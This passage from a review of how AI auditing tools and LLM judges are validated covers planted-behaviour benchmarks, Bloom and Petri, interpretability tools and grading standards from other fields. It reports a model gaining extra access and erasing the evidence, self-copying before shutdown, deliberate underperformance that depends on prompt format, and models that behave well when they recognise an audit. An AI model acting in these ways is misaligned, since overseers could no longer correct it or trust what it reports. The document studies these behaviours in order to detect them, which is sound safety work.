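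Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator may submit ten guesses, only one of which has to be right. The benchmark therefore does not penalise wrong guesses. A tool that led the investigator to make nine wrong guesses for every right one could still get a perfect score.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on some of ten listed attributes. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, so a wrong theory of the rule lowered its accuracy. A third of the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third had learned to give a false explanation, and a third had no training in explaining themselves.

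Asking the models for explanations worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how strongly each attribute influences the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Two popular alternatives gave no reliable benefit: the *logit lens*, which converts activations at intermediate stages into words, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into separate features. Without the truthful models for comparison, researchers could easily credit a white-box tool with finding something they could have learned by asking the model.

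### The judges inside auditing tools

Automated auditors usually include an LLM judge, which needs to be validated separately. Bloom, an open-source tool developed at Anthropic, measures how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher specifies. It generates scenarios, simulates the user and any software, and has a judge score each conversation from 1 to 10.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, scored 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared 11 judges' scores with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the figure for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers finished the judge's instructions before scoring these conversations, which is good practice. But they had refined the instructions by studying mistakes made by Opus and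 Sonnet, which probably gave those two an advantage over the other nine.

Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more, so the level of the scores matters as well as their order. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus agreed with people most consistently on low and high scores, and the few large disagreements showed no pattern.

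Bloom's developers tested the whole tool on planted behaviours. They wrote instructions that gave Claude models ten unusual traits, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared the scores with those of the same models without instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, but Bloom was right to find no difference there, since the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

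This comparison has the strength of including controls, but the tool was told which trait to look for. Its results also depend on which model simulates the user. For a model meant to grow increasingly enthusiastic, most simulators produced a difference of about 6 points between the planted and ordinary versions, while GPT-5 produced a difference of 1. A low score can therefore mean that the simulated user did not provoke the behaviour.

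Petri, a related tool, searches more broadly and has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, an auditor model holds simulated conversations based on short instructions, a judge scores them, and people review the most concerning ones. The reviewers don't see low-scoring conversations, so they can catch the judge's false alarms but not the concerning behaviour it misses.

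AuditBench provides some evidence about what Petri misses. When given Petri's summaries, the investigator found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Petri's default instructions focus on opportunities for serious sabotage, and the investigator relied on the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

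A model may also get a reassuring score because it missed a key fact in the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Petri audits that gave models a chance to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored 0 without considering copying themselves, because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their scores are weak evidence about what they would do if they noticed.

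### From planted to natural behaviour

A tool's success rate on planted behaviours applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they are. The researchers compared 33 models that had planted behaviours with the same models before the planting. They ran both versions on the first few words of random web pages and averaged the difference in activations. That difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. For a model taught false facts about baking cakes, it translated into words such as "Culinary". An AI investigator given this information did more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the model at identifying the training's general purpose, and over 30 times as well at identifying details.

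A behaviour that emerges from broad training may leave no such concentrated trace, and the auditor may have no earlier version of the model to compare it with. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, which suggested an easy way to make models with planted behaviours more realistic.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing in unrelated data does not reliably make a planted behaviour harder to find. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, in 61 small models. They adjusted the methods so that each quirk appeared about equally often under all of them. Across eight comparisons, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, made it easier in two, and made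 little difference in four.

Other choices had larger effects. *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in *distilled* models, which had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Quirks were also usually among the hardest to find when the researchers built them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which are far larger. But the results show that a tool can find a planted behaviour in one model and miss the same behaviour, at the same strength, in another.

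Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find than if it had arisen naturally, because careless training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain why the logit lens performed poorly in *Pando*.

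This weakens an argument Zhong and colleagues make for their benchmark, which is that a tool that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to cope with a real audit. The argument holds only if the simple setting is easier, and it may not be if the model is damaged. Success rates on models with planted behaviour can overstate or understate how well a tool would do in a real audit.

Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both recommend testing each tool on models whose hidden behaviours were planted in many different ways. If a tool works on all of them, its success is less likely to depend on a quirk of one planting method. Behaviours that arise naturally could still differ from all the planted ones, so researchers also need test cases that nobody planted.

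### Natural cases with known answers

Some natural behaviours can be verified independently of the method being tested. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use several to test a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B answers 31 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks one option. The square marks the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong answer in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers ask it again without the square. If its answer changes, the square influenced the model. An LLM judge then tries to tell from the tool's sentences alone whether the square had an influence.

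In another experiment, Qwen has to look something up with a broken tool, so any result it reports must be invented. The researchers then check whether the sentences describe the result as fake. In both cases, the correct verdict doesn't depend on the method being tested, and nobody trained the behaviour into the model.

Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the tool raised its scores on most of their tests, but not on the one with the misleading square, where longer training didn't help either. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. The experiment with invented results was too noisy to compare versions of the tool.

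The tool also has a built-in check, in which a second model tries to reconstruct the original activations from the sentences. This resembles Roxanne's comparison of the gauge with itself, but it is a little more informative because a reconstruction can fail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the check tests only whether the sentences contain enough information. It doesn't penalise false statements added to them. Bazzani and Mossing reduced such statements with a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a judge could verify. When they applied the reward throughout training, the sentences became vague.

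Real audits offer a different kind of evidence. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The tool's sentences described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The model's actions confirm the removal and make this motive plausible, but only the tool's sentences state the motive directly.

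In another case, the sentences suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. This is weaker support for the tool, because nothing else confirms what the sentences suggested. One way to test this would be to change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

### Models that recognise a test

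A model that recognises an audit may behave well until the audit is over. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier findings that leading models can behave differently under evaluation, and their Oak model is a crude imitation of this. It did badly on hacking tasks when the tool list had the usual four-space indentation, and performed as well as it could when the indentation was two spaces. Auditors who used only the usual format would not see its full ability.

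Most models with planted behaviours don't try to detect audits, so success rates measured on them can be far too high. Suppose a tool finds a behaviour in 60% of audits in which the model doesn't suppress it. If a model detects three quarters of its audits and suppresses the behaviour in all of those, the tool will succeed in only 15% of audits overall, but validation on models that don't detect audits would still give 60%.

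White-box tools could help here because they don't necessarily need the model to misbehave during the test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, names Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Nanda's team has turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on safety problems where it can measure progress.

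### How far developers rely on these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety within 18 months than to fully explaining how models work. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

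Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The validation studies support that caution. Tools of this kind miss so many planted behaviours that the absence of an alarm is a poor reason to trust a model. An alarm can still be worth investigating, even if many are false, provided that people have time to check them.

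The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which Claude has already misbehaved. False alarms about whether something happened matter much less in these cases, because people already know what the model did. The investigators want to know why the model did it, which is close to what Bazzani and Mossing measured with the misleading square. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results there.

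## What standards should a grader meet before it is relied on?

Anthropic's interpretability team judged that its monitors were not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but AI developers have no agreed standard for such tools. Educational testing, forensic science and medicine faced the same problem earlier, and each settled on a different kind of requirement.

| Field | What the standard requires | Who has to meet it | What follows from failure |
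|---|---|---|---|
| Educational testing | Close agreement with human scores, overall and for subgroups | The organisation that runs the test | People score the answers, or developers retrain the scoring engine |
| Forensic science | Error rates measured on samples whose origin is known | Those who want a court to rely on the method | A judge may exclude the evidence |
| Medicine | A full account of how a study measured a test's accuracy | The researchers who publish the study | A journal may ask for changes or reject the paper |

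### Agreement thresholds in essay scoring

Testing organisations were scoring essays by computer long before LLMs. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, proposed rules for using these scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. Their paper, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, calls for evidence that the scoring method suits the test's purpose, agrees with human scores, relates sensibly to independent measures of the same skill, works across different tasks and versions of the test, and has acceptable consequences for test-takers, including subgroups.

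*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the framework's numerical limits became common practice. Agreement between the engine and human raters should be at least 0.70, usually measured by *quadratic weighted kappa*, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A correlation of 0.70 means that the automated scores account for about half of the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). Agreement should also be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters, so if two people reach 0.85, an engine at 0.72 fails. The engine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

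The framework sets a stricter limit of 0.10 standard deviations for each subgroup, because opposite biases can cancel out in the overall average. An engine that marks half the candidates 0.2 standard deviations too high and the other half 0.2 too low has an average error of zero.

Researchers still use the 0.70 threshold for LLM judges, as in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026). In the essay experiments described earlier, Arawjo's panel of six judges would narrowly miss it, and both Claude Sonnet versions that Sunkavalli compared would fall far short.

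Comparing an automated grader with human raters is a lenient test when the raters agree poorly with each other. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. An automated grader could therefore match a single professor and still be far less reliable than the panel's average.

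Casabianca and colleagues examine a measure that allows for inconsistent raters. It uses the *true score*, meaning the average that a very large number of raters would give an answer:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score ÷ variance of the true scores)

PRMSE is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for an engine that gives every answer the average score. Estimating it requires some answers that two people have scored. The researchers report one test question with a PRMSE of only 0.25, although its weighted kappa was 0.86 and its average score was almost exactly right. On a single set of scores, that kappa and average score would imply a PRMSE above 0.4, so the figures may come from different samples.

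Texas applied standards of this kind in spring 2024, when an engine scored 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading and language arts tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. About 28% of the answers also went to human scorers, who couldn't see the engine's scores and whose scores became final. Roughly 10% of all answers were sent to them at random, and the rest of the 28% were sent because the engine reported low confidence or detected something unusual. The engine agreed poorly with people on the low-confidence answers, so its confidence was useful for identifying answers that people should score.

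Cambium Assessment, which built the engine, retrained it during the testing period on part of the random sample. According to the report, every question met the performance criteria on the full random sample, but that sample includes answers used for retraining. The roughly 15% of the retraining data that the company held back is a fairer test.

According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, the state compared the engine's scores with human scores for male, female, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and white students before adopting it. Those five groups don't separate out students still learning English, whose writing may be especially hard for an engine to score.

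Meeting these criteria did not end the dispute. One superintendent told The Texas Tribune (2024) that districts had not seen in enough detail how the engine worked. In 2025, Dallas asked for human rescoring of thousands of exams, and more than a third came back with higher scores (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). That share is not the engine's error rate, because the district had good reason to choose exams that looked underscored, and a second human reader would have changed some human scores too. The state's random sample is much better evidence of overall accuracy, but the rescoring gave individual students a way to get a mistake corrected.

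### Measured error rates in forensic science

Forensic examiners often decide by eye whether two fingerprints or two bullets have the same source. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that the only way to validate a method that depends on human judgement is to measure how often examiners get the right answer. It called this a *black-box test* because the test considers only the examiners' answers, not how they reached them. The organisers know the right answers because they prepared the samples, for example by firing bullets from known guns. Ideally, examiners don't know which cases are tests, since they might take more care if they did.

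In Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016), an official at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said the central question was "Do you have data to support your claims?" Often there were no such data. Summary slides from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), on the Department of Justice website, cover seven forensic methods. Two had clear evidence of reliability, three had never been tested empirically, and one had a single well-designed test. The seventh was reliable only for a range of cases that still had to be defined. For fingerprints, FBI studies found about one error in 600, with an upper confidence limit of one in 300. A court should be told the one-in-300 figure, because the data can't rule it out.

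PCAST could only advise, and those it criticised objected strongly. The NDAA (2016), an association of US prosecutors, said that PCAST had imposed its criteria unilaterally and that courts decide what evidence to admit. The FBI (2016) complained that PCAST applied its criteria inconsistently and never said how many studies would be enough.

The prosecutors were right that courts decide whether to admit a method, but that authority doesn't show how often the method is wrong. The FBI's complaint about numbers is stronger, because nobody can meet an unstated standard. However, a count of studies would be a poor standard, because the number of comparisons in the studies and how closely they resemble real casework matter more. An abstract for the American Academy of Forensic Sciences conference (AAFS, 2018) faulted the report for lacking peer review but noted that forensic scientists were continuing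 to run black-box studies.

An LLM judge can be tested in the same way. A plausible written explanation of its verdict doesn't replace that test, just as an examiner's long experience doesn't replace testing the examiner.

### Reporting rules in medicine

Medical researchers have a checklist called STARD, short for Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. The 2015 version lists 30 items that a study of a diagnostic test should report, including how the researchers chose patients, what the reference standard was, whether the people applying it knew the test result, and what happened to unclear results. The checklist sets no minimum accuracy. Readers can use the reported details to look for several biases that can also affect the validation of a grader.

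*Spectrum bias* arises when a study compares obviously ill patients with healthy volunteers and leaves out the difficult cases in between. A grader's validation set has the same fault if it contains only excellent and terrible answers. In 1999, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues compared published studies of diagnostic tests and found that those with separate groups of ill and healthy people overstated the diagnostic odds ratio, a common measure of accuracy, about threefold. That overstatement would make a test that classifies 83% of each group correctly appear to classify 90% correctly.

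*Verification bias* arises when a test's result affects which cases are checked against the reference standard. Suppose a safety judge grades 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 60 of the harmful ones and 90 harmless ones. People review all 150 flagged conversations but only 5% of the other 9,850. In that 5%, they find 2 of the 40 harmful conversations the judge missed. If they count only the cases they reviewed, the judge seems to have caught 60 of 62 harmful conversations, or 97%. But each of those 2 missed conversations represents about 20 in the full unflagged set, so the corrected figure is 60 of 100, or 60%.

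*Incorporation bias* occurs when the test result forms part of the reference standard, as when a judge helps write the labels used to check it. *Review bias* occurs when the person applying the reference standard already knows the test result. Texas guards against review bias by hiding the engine's scores from its human scorers.

Researchers have to follow STARD only as far as journals enforce it, and a report can meet the standard in full even if the test it describes is useless. But STARD helps readers see how a study might have inflated its numbers, which a fixed threshold does not.

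### Standards proposed for AI evaluation

Norman and colleagues turn their study of 21 judges into a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, to be completed before anyone deploys an LLM judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report how far the win rate for one position is from 50%.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, at temperature zero and without reusing stored responses.
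4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps take little effort and would catch some common mistakes, but they work better as a list of measurements than as a pass/fail test. Only the last step sets a limit, and a judge with a repeatability of 0.94 and severe position bias would not trigger it. The protocol sets no minimum kappa, so Mixtral 8x22B, which had a position bias of only 0.058, could satisfy it despite being right on just 66% of JudgeBench pairs. The protocol also relies on public benchmarks instead of the outputs that the judge will grade, and it doesn't include sensitivity and specificity.

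Chen and colleagues, who ran the census of self-improving AI systems, propose a standard in which the evidence required depends on the claim. The table lists their main requirements and how many studies reported the relevant test. It covers the 90 studies that described their own systems as self-improving.

| Claim | Evidence required | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Results on tasks that played no part in selecting it | 54 of 90 |
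| Gains build up over time | Independent scores for intermediate versions | 27 of the 45 making the claim |
| The process works repeatedly | Independent scores for at least two complete runs | 20 of 90 |
| The system has become better at improving systems | Old and new improvement procedures, run from the same start with equal resources | 4 of the 26 making the claim |

Researchers who also claim that these gains in the ability to improve are growing would need to repeat the last comparison over time. The advantage of this arrangement is that those who claim only a better product don't have to prove anything about the process.

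When an LLM judge supplies the final scores, researchers should, under the standard, explain how it is related to the judge used during development, since bias shared by the two can inflate the measured gain. They should also measure its agreement with a reference on outputs produced *after* optimisation. If the system's own grader is on the final panel, they should report results with and without it. In one study that reported both, an AI system for writing proofs appeared to beat a human-engineered baseline, but it scored 4.03 against the baseline's 4.08 when its own grader was excluded.

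Official guidance is more general. The International Network advises validating automated scoring on a representative sample, but this advice is not binding. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations is also voluntary. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it asks for evaluations that are reproducible, internally valid (the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test) and externally valid (the result holds outside the test). The code doesn't specify how accurate a grader has to be.

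The AI Act is stricter about some uses of graders. Nagl explains that it classes systems for evaluating students' learning as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, their providers must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and record-keeping, and institutions that use them must appoint competent overseers with the authority to intervene. German examination law also requires the examiner to read every script personally and forbids marking a defensible, well-argued solution wrong because it differs from the model answer. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automated graders give credit for such solutions, so a high agreement figure would not show that a grader meets this legal requirement.

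The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else's decision draws strongly on it. If an examiner simply approves the machine's grade, the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions may therefore still apply.

### How often researchers validate their judges

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation (43%).

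Of the 679 papers that used LLM judges, 254 (37%) compared them with people. The paper's abstract emphasises a figure of under 8%, but that is a share of all papers, including those with no judge to validate. The practice doesn't seem to be spreading, since about 35% of the papers that used judges made the comparison in 2025 (16% of all papers that year).

Another 179 papers reported both human and automated evaluations without comparing them, and in 76% of these papers, both evaluations measured at least one of the same qualities. If the people and automated judges in those papers rated the same outputs, simple calculations comparing their ratings could have raised the share of validated judges from 37% to about 58%.

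LLMs extracted these facts from the papers. Researchers checked 90 papers by hand and agreed with the LLMs 89% of the time on whether a comparison existed, so the true share could be several points higher or lower. Some of the other papers may have relied on earlier validations of the same judge. Under Yang and colleagues' checklist, researchers can do this if a public benchmark covers the quality in question, and otherwise should label a sample for each quality. Checking each quality matters because, in the papers Yang and colleagues read by hand, median correlations between judges and people were moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence.

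The self-improvement census suggests a similar problem. Only 60% of the studies tested on tasks that hadn't been used for selection, and the human-coded sample suggests that the true figure is lower. Of the other 36 studies, 14 used the same tasks for selection and testing, 5 kept only some of the test tasks separate, 8 didn't report whether the tasks were separate, and 9 evaluated only on the development tasks.

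Results can differ greatly on tasks that were not used in development. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent whose accuracy rose from 51% to 93% on the tasks used to develop it, but by only 10 and 13 points on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks may have been harder to improve on, but a reader who saw only the development score would expect much larger gains on them than the agent achieved.

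### Who should do the checking

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts and drug firms can't approve their own drugs. They add that regulators can demand evaluations but rarely have the expertise to design them. Their organisation, Forum AI, builds independent evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

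Companies prepare their own accounts, and drug firms usually run their own trials, but outsiders set the rules, inspect the evidence and decide whether to accept it. By analogy, a developer could collect most of the validation data for its grader, provided that someone else chose the sample and checked some of the labels.

Control over the sample matters because a developer can get a flattering result without falsifying anything. If it tries ten versions of a judge on the same labelled answers and reports only the best score, that score will tend to overstate how well the judge performs, as can also happen with a self-improving system. An outsider who tested the judge on fresh labelled answers would detect the inflation.

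An outside evaluator's errors may not be independent of the grader's. An auditor whose LLM judge shares the weaknesses of the developer's grader will confirm that grader's mistakes. A developer, meanwhile, can use independent labels, as Cambium's report on its own engine does with scores from people who couldn't see the engine's verdicts. Good validation needs labels whose errors are unrelated to the grader's and someone willing to publish a bad result, and using an outside evaluator helps mainly with the second.

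Developers can reply that outsiders lack access, expertise or money. Access is a real problem when auditors check broad claims about a company, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind its assessment. Checking a grader requires less access, because an auditor needs a random sample of outputs, the grader's verdicts and correct labels, but not the model's parameters or training data. A physician can label medical answers without knowing how the grader works. Labelling 300 short answers is affordable, but grading 300 replications of machine-learning papers would take thousands of hours. For work like that, an auditor may only be able to recheck a small part of the developer's evidence.

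Independent evaluators also need checking. Goldfarb and colleagues sensibly keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this secrecy also prevents readers from finding mistakes in the questions. Letting a second evaluator inspect the questions in confidence would reduce this problem.

Some outside checking is becoming mandatory. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. How much this improves graders will depend on what the auditors examine, because auditors who check only that a company followed its own procedures could approve a badly validated grader. The EU code also calls for independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. A company that can't find one must account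 for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

A single threshold, such as a kappa of 0.70, treats a grader as equally fit for every use. But someone who relies on a grader bears the cost of its mistakes, and wrong passes rarely cost the same as wrong fails:

total cost = wrong passes × cost of a wrong pass + wrong fails × cost of a wrong fail

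The two graders in the first section were each right on 89 of 100 answers. One wrongly passed 8 answers and wrongly failed 3, while the other wrongly failed 11 and wrongly passed none. The table compares the total severity of their mistakes in two situations, counting each mistake of the less serious kind as 1.

| Grader | Medical advice: a wrong pass costs 20 | Collecting ideas: a wrong fail costs 5 |
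|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong passes, 3 wrong fails | 163 | 23 |
| No wrong passes, 11 wrong fails | 11 | 55 |

No standard based on overall accuracy could tell these two graders apart.

The same reasoning shows how certain a user should be before accepting an answer. Accepting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a wrong pass is lower than that of a wrong fail, which means:

probability that the answer is correct > cost of a wrong pass ÷ (cost of a wrong pass + cost of a wrong fail)

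For the medical advice, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. Only 88% of the lenient grader's passes were correct, so its approval isn't enough. For collecting ideas, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, so its approval is more than enough.

A third option is to have a person check the answer. Since 8 of the 65 passes were wrong, checking each pass is worthwhile if a check costs less than about 12% of the loss from a wrong pass, assuming the person is always right. A grader that is too inaccurate to use alone can therefore still save work by reducing how many answers people have to read. Texas similarly sends people the answers that its engine scores with the least confidence.

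These costs should reflect the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. If the lenient grader's false-positive rate were 35%, the top of its plausible range, it would make 14 wrong passes instead of 8, raising the cost for medical advice from 163 to 283. Where mistakes are serious, it is safer to use the upper limit, as with the fingerprint figure of one in 300. The cost also depends on the mix of answers. With the weaker model from the first section, the same grader would make 16 wrong passes and 1 wrong fail, for a cost of 321.

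Scoring errors matter less when each score is a small part of a decision. The writing question that Casabianca and colleagues studied was worth 2 of the test's 43 points, so a one-point error changed a student's total by about 2% of the available marks. In an exam with a single essay, a comparable error could decide whether the student passed. The researchers therefore consider a test's length and stakes when suggesting limits for PRMSE.

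The people who choose a grader's threshold may not be the ones harmed by its errors. If a safety grader wrongly fails a model, the developer is delayed, but if it wrongly passes a dangerous one, much of the harm falls on other people. A developer that considered only the harm to itself would choose too lenient a threshold, even if it had measured the grader's error rates perfectly.
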